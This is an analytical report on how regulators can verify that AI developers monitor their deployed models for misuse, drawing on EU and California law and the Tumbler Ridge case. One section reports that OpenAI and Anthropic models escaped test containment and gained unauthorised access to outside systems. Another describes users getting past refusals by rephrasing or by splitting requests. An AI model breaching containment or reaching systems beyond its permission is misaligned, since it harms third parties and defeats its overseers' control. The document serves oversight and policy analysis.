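# Enforcing and verifying duties to monitor deployed AI models for misuse

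## What monitoring duties require and what would prove compliance

Misuse monitoring is a developer's continuing work to detect, investigate and stop harmful use of its AI model after release. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT, and Anthropic does it for Claude. Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around this by rephrasing until the model answers, or by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Monitoring gives the company a chance to notice these users and cut off their access.

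The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to manage large-scale risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce those obligations since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It is hard for a regulator to check whether a company does what it promised, because the monitoring happens on the company's own servers, where software and staff review conversations that almost nobody else is allowed to read.

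### The monitoring pipeline

Monitoring starts with software that scans what users type and what the model answers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's tools. A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as instructions for making a weapon. A reasoning model can assess a longer exchange against a written policy. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, and a blocklist is a list of forbidden items. The company has to choose the score at which a classifier flags text. Lowering that threshold catches more misuse but also sends more harmless conversations to reviewers.

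Some of this scanning happens while the model is answering, so that the software can block the answer, and some happens later. In a May 2025 report on its stricter safeguards against help with weapons, Anthropic treated real-time classifiers and "offline monitoring" as separate parts of the system, alongside a bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who find weaknesses) and a rapid response procedure.

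Later stages depend on stored logs of the prompts, the answers, and which account sent each prompt and when. Logs vary in how much they reveal about a person. When a business builds a product on Claude, its customers reach the model through the business's account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets the business decide whether to pass on an identifier for each customer. Identifiers let Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely. Without them, Anthropic may see the activity of thousands of people as coming from a single account.

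Human reviewers then look at what the software flagged. At OpenAI, trained staff examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without determining intent. They dismiss the case, find a violation, or pass it up for closer review. Cases can also start with a user report. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, restrictions and termination among the possible sanctions. After a ban, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.

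A threat investigation involves more than banning one account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes detecting suspicious activity, working out what the actor was doing and (where the evidence allows) who it was, then banning the accounts involved, improving the classifiers and sharing the findings. Leads come from Anthropic's own tools, outside intelligence partners and public sources. The published findings can be quite detailed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes a group of accounts that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins across social media platforms and to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden.

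A few cases end with a report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, it also commits to reporting accounts that involve apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. But OpenAI says that most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. An outsider who counted police reports would therefore see only a small part of what the pipeline does.

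### Where the duty comes from

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, including risk from the model's use, and to track, document and report serious incidents. It does not mention monitoring users. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the Act's duties, gives more detail. Developers that do not follow the Code must show another adequate means of compliance. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

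Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories undertake to conduct "appropriate post-market monitoring" to learn whether the model's systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether they need to update the safety report they owe the AI Office. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. The measure lists eleven example methods, including privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, user feedback forms, bug bounties and watching public forums. Signatories must take these examples into account but need not adopt them. Measure 5.1 likewise gives monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as one example of a safety mitigation. An AI Office official who wanted to fault a company for never analysing its logs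 would therefore have to argue that monitoring without such analysis was not "appropriate" to the risk.

California imposes a monitoring duty less directly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute sets out ten topics for the framework, and monitoring of users is not among them. The closest are mitigations for catastrophic risk and the handling of critical safety incidents. The duty to monitor arises mainly when a company writes monitoring into its framework, because it must then do what it wrote or face civil penalties. The company must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This somewhat rewards vagueness, because a promise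 of "robust monitoring" is much harder for the state to check than a promise of human review of every high-risk flag within a day.

The AI Act and SB 53 both concern large-scale harm. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's usage policies cover weapons development but also ordinary threats. Evidence about how OpenAI handled one violent user is therefore evidence about how its monitoring works, even where it shows no breach of either law.

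### Existence, operation, effectiveness

A verifier can try to establish three things about a monitoring system. Existence means that the system is there: the classifiers run on live traffic, the company employs reviewers, and someone has written down what they should do. Operation means that the system runs as described, so that flags reach reviewers, reviewers apply the written criteria, and bans follow when they should. Effectiveness means that it catches misuse. The natural measure of effectiveness is the miss rate, the share of real or seeded misuse that monitoring fails to flag. ("Seeded" misuse is a harmless imitation that a tester sends through the live service on purpose.)

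Proof that a company runs its monitoring system properly can look like proof that the system catches misuse. Suppose a company shows that its staff reviewed all 10,000 of last month's flags on time and decided each one according to its procedures. It could have that record whatever share of misuse its software missed, because the record covers only the cases the software flagged.

The Code makes roughly the same distinction. At least once a year after a model's release, signatories themselves assess their "adherence" to their framework (whether they followed it) and the framework's "adequacy" (whether its measures are right for the risk).

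OpenAI's handling of one user shows that a company can detect misuse and ban the user without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that the company had closed it after human review. He wrote that OpenAI did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time.

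An inspector with that file could have passed OpenAI on existence and, at least for this account, on operation, since each stage took place in the order the company describes. But Van Rootselaar, who went on to kill eight people, had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, yet O'Leary conceded that the company discovered the second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. The system failed on effectiveness, and no check of whether staff followed procedure on the first account would have exposed that failure.

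Even here, the outside evidence is limited. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's other detection tools flagged the second account for its content. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, asked the company and got no answer, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. If the tools flagged the account and nobody acted, operation failed as well, and if they did not flag it, the classifiers also missed the account. Outsiders also cannot tell from one miss, however terrible, how many other returning users the system caught.

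The decision not to call the police is a separate matter, because the company had noticed the user and made a judgement. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today under its newer, more flexible criteria. A verifier who checks only whether staff applied the criteria will not find out that the criteria were bad.

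### What evidence a verifier can use

The kinds of evidence differ in how far up these levels they reach.

| Evidence | Highest level it can reach | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (frameworks, procedures, staffing plans) | Existence | Staff may not follow a written procedure |
| Logs and case files | Operation | Case files cover only what someone noticed; raw logs show misses only after a fresh search |
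| Staff interviews | Operation | Staff know about backlogs and shortcuts, but not about cases that never reached them |
| Seeded tests | Effectiveness | The result holds for the kinds of misuse the testers imitated |
| Whistleblowers | Operation, sometimes effectiveness | Someone must know of the problem and take the risk of reporting it |
| Incidents that victims or police find first | Effectiveness, one miss at a time | Nobody knows how many similar cases the company caught |

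Documents are the easiest evidence to get. Signatories of the Code must keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model's release, and must keep track of their processes and key decisions so they can show them to the AI Office on request. In California, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years. Records of decisions as well as policies can partly show that monitoring is operating in practice, although they come from the company under examination.

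Case files are better evidence, provided the verifier picks them. The influence operation case in OpenAI's June 2026 report shows that investigators did real work, and it would be hard to fake. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the report cannot show what share of flagged cases are investigated this way. An inspector who drew flagged accounts at random and followed each from flag to outcome would learn much more about how monitoring ordinarily works.

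A verifier could in principle learn more from raw logs by running a different, more sensitive classifier over stored conversations to see what the company's own tools missed. But the company would need to have kept the conversations, and the verifier would need permission to search the records of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

Seeded tests avoid that second problem because the tester writes the conversations. The tester also knows how much "misuse" went in, so counting what the company flagged gives a miss rate. No other evidence in the table is designed to do this. The tests' main weakness is realism, since a test account that asks crude questions about nerve agents may be easier to catch than a patient chemist with a plausible cover story.

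Insiders sometimes know about failures that leave little trace in formal records. The AI Office has opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, and a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report violations and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Details of how monitoring operates can also reach the public through the press. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, and that some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, which the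 law did not require.

The Code also gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and protects them from retaliation for testing it. This access helps them find out what the model can do if misused, but the Code gives them no right to see the logs, the flags or the reviewers' decisions.

### Why checking is hard

The developer holds nearly all the evidence and may resist disclosing it. OpenAI is asking a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and is trying to block the release of thousands of messages between the shooter and ChatGPT, according to McIntyre. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the company had also gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner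 to produce documents. Both disputes concern a known user and a known crime. A regulator who wants to examine monitoring in general, without a specific victim, has a weaker case for seeing the records.

Privacy is a serious objection to letting outside inspectors read conversations freely. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. OpenAI limits what its own reviewers can see and has them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Anthropic asks business customers who pass on user identifiers to hash them first, which scrambles them so they no longer reveal who the person is. Giving an outside inspector free access to conversations would undo much of this protection, and most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

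Misuse is also rare. The Wall Street Journal reported that "hundreds" of users asked about biological weapons and poisons over roughly a year, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter. That is about one user in a million, so an inspector who picked ten thousand users at random would probably find no one who had asked.

The hardest problem is that a missed case produces no flag, no review and no file. In OpenAI's work against child sexual exploitation, expert human review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Under that rule, a conversation that gets past the classifier reaches a reviewer only if some other lead, such as a user report, points to it. The log may survive for a while, but nobody has a reason to open it. The Code warns of a version of this problem, in which information about serious incidents "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented"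 by the time a company learns of one. Its remedy is to have companies document relevant information before incidents occur and keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. That rule doesn't cover an ordinary-looking conversation that nobody connected to an incident.

Incident reports have the same blind spot, because the reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of a problem. Under the Code, a signatory must report a death within ten days of becoming aware that its model was involved. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and file fewer reports, so it may look safer than a competitor that searches harder.

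### Models that run outside the developer's servers

All of this assumes that people use the model through the developer's own service. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer can't see prompts or keep logs of this private use, and has no account to ban. Users can also retrain their copy to remove its refusals. A cloud company that hosts the model may monitor its own customers, but those logs belong to the cloud company.

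Several of the Code's example methods still work for downloaded models because they don't require access to conversations: searching software repositories and known malware for signs of the model's use, following public forums and social media, and taking incident reports from outsiders. These methods detect traces that misuse leaves in public, often after the harm is done. A verifier could confirm that a developer employs people to do this work and that they do it. Estimating how much misuse they miss would be close to guesswork, because private use leaves no central record and a seeded test has to run through a live service. If the developer also hosts the same model, a verifier can test the monitoring there, but a good result would not show how well misuse of the downloaded copies is detected.

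The most important decisions for such models therefore come before release. Under Measure 5.1, signatories choose safety mitigations that suit how they distribute the model. One example is to withhold the parameters at first and widen access gradually, based on what monitoring finds. The developer cannot recall the parameters once they are public. In California, if a developer does not commit in its framework to monitoring downloaded copies, the state has no such commitment to enforce.

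## The AI Office's first information requests, August 2026

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such developers in the EU and so saw the process from the recipients' side. Recipients of a request must provide documents or answers or risk fines. Some requests were about how developers monitor the use of their models after release.

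### Who received letters, and about what

The letters became public on 26 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview. According to her account in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission put safety questions to some developers of "the most advanced" models. It also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

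The safety questions covered how developers protect models against theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use once a model is available to the public. Virkkunen gave nearly the same list in a speech in Dublin on 14 October: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Little else is public about the monitoring question. Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office wanted a general description or figures and case files, and those would prove very different things.

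Several reports do not distinguish between the two groups. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said on 26 August that more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia were asked about safety, security and training. An AFP story of 1 September, carried in The Star as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, reports that the Commission confirmed the same number and that the questionnaires were "mostly" about safety and copyright. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), dates Virkkunen's confirmation to 29 August and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients.

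Euractiv's version is probably right, because it comes from the commissioner herself, though these accounts could lead a reader to conclude that 30 companies had to explain how they monitor their users. It also fits Mätzler's account that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The difference over dates is minor. The Commission had confirmed the letters by 26 August, and AFP reported a further confirmation on 1 September.

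Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies had received safety questions, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply to Euractiv's inquiries. She said some developers received no letter because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. The lack of a letter is therefore little indication of how good a company's monitoring is.

### Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

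In October, attention shifted from the use of models to their escape. OpenAI had acknowledged in July that its models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the two cases as a test of the new law. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests.

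The Commission itself named the two companies on 25 November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, had contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents". It did so after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The AI Office asked the companies about all instances of models breaching containment, any effects on the EU, and any changes the companies had since made to their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

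These look like a second set of letters, since the panel could hardly have contributed in October to questions sent in August. But the Commission gave no date for them, and it is unclear whether Euronews was describing these letters or the earlier ones. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the security part of the August requests already covered containment, meaning whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

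No company's reply had become public by early December 2026, and the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and no fine. The August letters were a preliminary step that might lead to an investigation, as AFP reported, although some headlines referred to an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, lets the Commission demand information and use its other investigative powers before it opens proceedings. The lack of announcements since August is therefore consistent with satisfactory answers, poor answers that officials are still reading, or extended deadlines.

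On 23 November, the AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions. It has also invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. This suggests the Office is interested in evidence beyond what it can get by letter, but a model evaluation need not examine how a company monitors its users.

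### How a request works under Article 91

Article 91 of the AI Act empowers the Commission to demand information, and the AI Office exercises that power. The European Commission's *Article 91* gives the current text.

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This is optional. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request, if it gives reasons and the information is necessary and proportionate for its own work.
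2. The Commission decides what to demand. It may ask for the documentation that the developer has to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information" that is necessary to assess compliance.
3. The Commission writes the request. It must state the legal basis and the purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
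4. The developer must supply the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they write.

The phrase "any additional information" matters most for monitoring. Article 55 does not mention logs or reviewers, and a developer's compliance documents may describe monitoring only in outline, but Article 91 lets the Commission request more than those documents contain. Its wording does not limit requests to existing documents, so the AI Office could plausibly require a company to count something it had never counted, such as the number of flags nobody reviewed within a week. The information must be necessary for assessing compliance, and a developer could object that thousands of private conversations are more than anyone needs for that purpose. The objection would be stronger against a demand for every conversation than against one for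 fifty case files with the names removed.

The implementing regulation lets a developer ask for a longer deadline if it gives reasons before the first one expires, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. The regulation also gives the Commission five years to fine a developer for a breach. Each request for information about that breach restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years, so a developer gains little by answering slowly in the hope that the case will lapse.

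### What "Simple request for information" means

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a technical term in other areas of EU law. When the Commission investigates a cartel, it can send a company a simple request or adopt a formal decision that obliges the company to reply. The company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request, only for answering it falsely. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes the same distinction. A lawyer who knew those laws might see the title of the AI Office's letter and advise the client that replying was optional.

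That advice would be wrong under the AI Act. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". The fines provision doesn't distinguish between kinds of request either. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently leaves an Article 91 request unanswered or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine in either case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

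The letter's title does not change the duty to answer, provided that the letter cites Article 91 as its legal basis. The one textual argument against this duty is that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn recipients about fines for bad answers but not about fines for silence, as with simple requests in cartel cases. That omission can hardly cancel a duty that the article's next paragraph plainly imposes.

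Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 does not require a second request, but Euractiv's account may still reflect how the AI Office plans to proceed. A regulator a few weeks into its powers may prefer to send a second request because a fine for silence would then be easier to defend in court.

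### Whether the Act covers incidents in testing

A request must help the Commission assess compliance with the Act, so its force depends on whether the Act imposes any duty. In October, lawyers disagreed about whether it did in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which happened while the companies were testing models.

The narrow reading starts from the Act's definitions. According to Huxiu's analysis, the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. These definitions delay the duties to test models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity until release. A model that escapes from a laboratory before then may do real damage without its developer having breached the Act. The analysis regards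 this as a structural gap in a law whose drafters had finished products in mind. The lawyers in Constantin's report also conclude that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

Virkkunen, by contrast, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several arguments support her view, some better than others.

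One argument comes from the European Commission's older guidance on internal use, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Under that guidance, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that used an unreleased frontier model for its daily work could already owe duties for it. The argument is weaker for testing, because putting a system into service means first using it for its intended purpose, and a company that examines a model in a sealed environment has arguably not begun to do that.

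Another argument is that the exemption for development does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out. The escaped models did act on real systems that belonged to other people. But the companies had not planned a real-world test, and the rule seems to be meant for planned tests. It would be odd if a containment failure changed the experiment's legal category, although it would also be odd if a developer kept a laboratory exemption after its models had reached outside systems.

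The better arguments depend on what the developer has already released. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Next Web reported in July that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack, including Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market then, an exemption for work before release does not obviously cover it. The narrow reading is stronger for a model that OpenAI had never released. No court has yet had to decide the question.

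The dispute over test environments changes little for misuse monitoring. A model that the public can use in the EU is on the market under either reading, so the AI Office can ask how a developer monitors ChatGPT or Claude. The uncertainty does affect the later questions about breaches of containment. Even there, the AI Office can fall back on its question about what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security practices, because those practices also protect released models.

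### What a written answer can prove

Suppose a developer says in a twelve-page reply to the monitoring question that it runs classifiers on every conversation, employs forty trained reviewers and aims to examine each serious flag within a day. The AI Office then has good evidence that the monitoring system exists, because a company is unlikely to invent forty employees in a signed letter when it could be fined 3% of its turnover for a false answer.

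The letter is much weaker evidence of how the monitoring operates in practice. A company can truthfully say it "aims to" decide within a day even if the average flag waits three weeks. The lawyers who draft such answers have the same reason to be vague as companies that write frameworks under SB 53. The answer is more useful if the AI Office also demands case files, because it can then check the dates of flags and decisions against the one-day target.

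Case files still cover only flagged conversations, and a developer may be unable to report what share of misuse its monitoring misses because it has never measured it. It can truthfully answer that it knows of no serious misuse that escaped detection, but a company that does very little monitoring could truthfully say the same.

By sending similar questions to several developers, the AI Office can compare their answers. If most report hundreds of flags for biological weapons per million users and one reports three, the Office knows which developer to question again. The comparison is rough because companies define flags differently and attract different users. The Office could use it only to decide where to look further, since the outlier might have a more precise classifier.

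The wording of a request also affects how risky it is for a developer to leave something out. In its requests about loss of control, the AI Office asked for all instances in which models had breached containment. A developer that omits one has given an incomplete answer, which Article 101 makes punishable if the omission was intentional or negligent. Omitting an awkward fact is much less risky when the developer is asked to "describe your approach".

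### Five questions that would get further

The following questions illustrate how the AI Office could use Article 91 to ask about misuse monitoring. They do not come from its letters.

1. *For each month since January, how many conversations did your tools flag in each risk category, how many did a person review, and how many were still waiting at the end of the month? Give the date of every change to a flagging threshold.* This tests operation. A sudden fall in the backlog looks less impressive if the company raised the threshold that week, so that fewer conversations reached the reviewers.

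2. *Send a numbered list of all serious flags from the last quarter, without content. The AI Office will then choose fifty numbers, and you will send the complete files with users' names removed.* The company has to fix the list before it knows which files officials will read, so it cannot select its best work.

3. *Rerun your classifiers on last quarter's stored conversations at a lower threshold. Have reviewers read a random sample of 500 newly flagged accounts, and report how many broke your rules.* This gives a first estimate of the miss rate.

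4. *Send the results of every test in the past year in which your staff or contractors imitated misuse on the live service, including tests that monitoring failed. If you ran none, say so.* These are seeded tests, though the company designed them itself. An answer of "none" would also be informative, because it would mean that the company had not used the most direct way to measure what it misses.

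5. *List every case in the past year in which you learned of serious misuse from the police, a victim, a journalist or another outsider. For each one, say whether your tools had already flagged the account, and when.* OpenAI's answer would have to include the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

To answer the third question, suppose the company originally flagged 1,000 accounts and its reviewers confirmed 400 as real misuse. The lower threshold flags 5,000 more. Reviewers read 500 of those and find 10 violations, a 2% rate that suggests about 100 among all 5,000. The original monitoring would then have caught 400 of about 500 cases and missed about 20%. Because the sample contains only 10 violations, sampling error alone means the number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 50 to 180, and the miss rate from about 11% to 31%. Even the upper figure may be too low, because neither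 count includes users who misuse the model but whose questions look innocent enough to go unflagged at both thresholds.

This question is also the one a developer could most easily resist. Answering it requires new work rather than existing records, since staff must read conversations that nobody had found suspicious, and it is possible only if the company still has the logs. The AI Office would have to argue that it needs some estimate of what gets through to assess whether monitoring is adequate. That seems a fair reading of "necessary", but it is untested. The fifth question takes much less work to answer and also addresses effectiveness, one case at a time. Another advantage is that other people know parts of the answer.

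### Contradicting a developer's answer

The threat of a fine for misleading answers works only if the AI Office can detect them. The Office has opened three channels that could provide evidence of misleading answers, and the European Commission announced them when enforcement began.

Any person or organisation can use the Complaint Tool. A researcher could report that ChatGPT had kept answering questions about nerve agents for weeks without OpenAI acting on the account, or a victim could report having warned the company about a stalker and heard nothing. Such reports would be directly relevant to an answer to the fifth question above. However, the tool is worded for alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, while Article 55 places the duty to monitor misuse on the provider of the underlying model. OpenAI provides both the ChatGPT system and its underlying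 model, so a complaint about ChatGPT would reach the right office, but the person complaining may describe the wrong breach.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaint channel, and they can see things that ordinary users cannot. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude knows whether Anthropic warned it about an abusive customer, and whether anyone replied when it reported one. But it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the implementing regulation entitles it to give its views before the Commission decides whether to drop the case.

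Employees who use the Whistleblower Tool are best placed to contradict an answer about how monitoring operates. An employee may know that twenty-five of the forty reviewers in the letter work mainly on spam, or that a manager raised a threshold because the queue had grown too long. Employees can say less about whether monitoring is effective, unless they have seen it fail internal tests.

Such evidence can be valuable even if it arrives late. The Commission has five years to fine a developer after it gives a misleading answer, so an engineer who left the company in 2029 could still expose a false reply from September 2026. If the Commission had relied on that reply to close formal proceedings, it could reopen them.

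The AI Office promises to keep what it receives through these channels confidential, but that may become harder if a case goes ahead. Once the Commission has sent a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can ask for access to the file. The implementing regulation then lets a small number of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted documents, which they must not share with the developer. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the developer's need to see it for its defence. An employee in a team of six might reasonably worry about how the Commission would weigh the two, since a single internal memo could identify its source.

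The AI Office can avoid some of this risk by using a tip to write a more specific request. If an employee reveals that the company produces a weekly report on its review backlog, the AI Office can demand a year of those reports under Article 91 without mentioning the employee. The reports then enter the file as the company's own documents. If the company replies that it keeps no such reports, the AI Office has reason to think the answer is false.

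## European powers to test models, inspect companies and impose fines

If a developer gives an inadequate answer to a request for information, the AI Office can test its model, and the Commission can order changes or impose a fine. In some cases officials can also enter the company's offices and question its staff. One set of powers covers general-purpose AI models. A second set, which lawmakers added to the AI Act in July 2026, covers AI systems, meaning products such as ChatGPT that a company builds around a model. The powers to enter offices and question staff are in the second set, although the duty to monitor misuse applies to models.

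### Testing a model under Article 92

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the Office obtained by request is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

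Written procedures cannot show what monitoring misses. So if the monitoring's effectiveness is in doubt, a developer that has sent the AI Office two hundred pages of procedures would have a weak argument that the Office already has enough information.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) and access to source code. The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 also lists the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, internal access, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also set minimum speeds and volumes, which would matter in a seeded test with thousands of conversations.

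The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, either from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Few people are qualified to assess frontier models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), so a strict ban might leave few candidates. A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts about the expert's independence arise.

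### Whether "the model" includes the monitoring around it

Misuse monitoring relies largely on classifiers, stored conversations, review queues and human reviewers, which are outside the model. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A developer could argue that this wording excludes its classifiers because they are separate software, its logs because they are records about customers, and its reviewers because they are not part of any model.

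There are good replies based on the text. One purpose of an evaluation is to assess whether the developer complies with its obligations, which include mitigating systemic risk under Article 55. An official can hardly judge a mitigation without looking at it. The access list also includes hosting infrastructure, which may also run the classifiers that block answers in real time. Employee-level access could, on a generous reading, include the screens where reviewers see flagged conversations.

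Under Article 92, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about "internal safeguards for preventing systemic risks" and other internal procedures before requesting access. This provision supports both sides. It shows that lawmakers thought safeguards were relevant to an evaluation, but it also suggests that they expected officials to learn about safeguards by talking to the developer and to use technical access only for the model itself.

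No court has ruled on how far these powers extend, but an evaluation would probably cover only some parts of the monitoring. Real-time classifiers are the easiest to include, because a tester encounters them when using the ordinary service. Logs and case files are easier to obtain through a request for information, which covers anything necessary for assessing compliance. Nothing in Articles 91 to 93 lets officials sit with a review team or question its members.

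The implementing regulation also requires the Commission to define the method and duration when a developer shares "real or near real-time information" through an API. This rule covers how data is shared and creates no new right to demand it. But it would suit daily reports from a developer to the AI Office on the number of flags, reviews and bans, which would reveal a sudden halt in reviewing within days.

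### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model. This protects ordinary evaluations. If officials are testing whether a model will help design a pathogen, for example, the developer should not be able to read the questions and train the model to refuse those in particular.

The same measure would defeat the purpose of a test of monitoring. This is an inference from how monitoring works, since the regulation does not discuss such tests. If an expert sent a hundred imitation requests about nerve agents through an account whose activity the developer did not record, a real-time classifier might still block some answers. But later scans and human reviewers would have no conversations to examine, so nobody could notice that one account had asked about nerve agents a hundred times. The developer would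 fail a test it had no chance to pass, or would reasonably refuse to accept the result.

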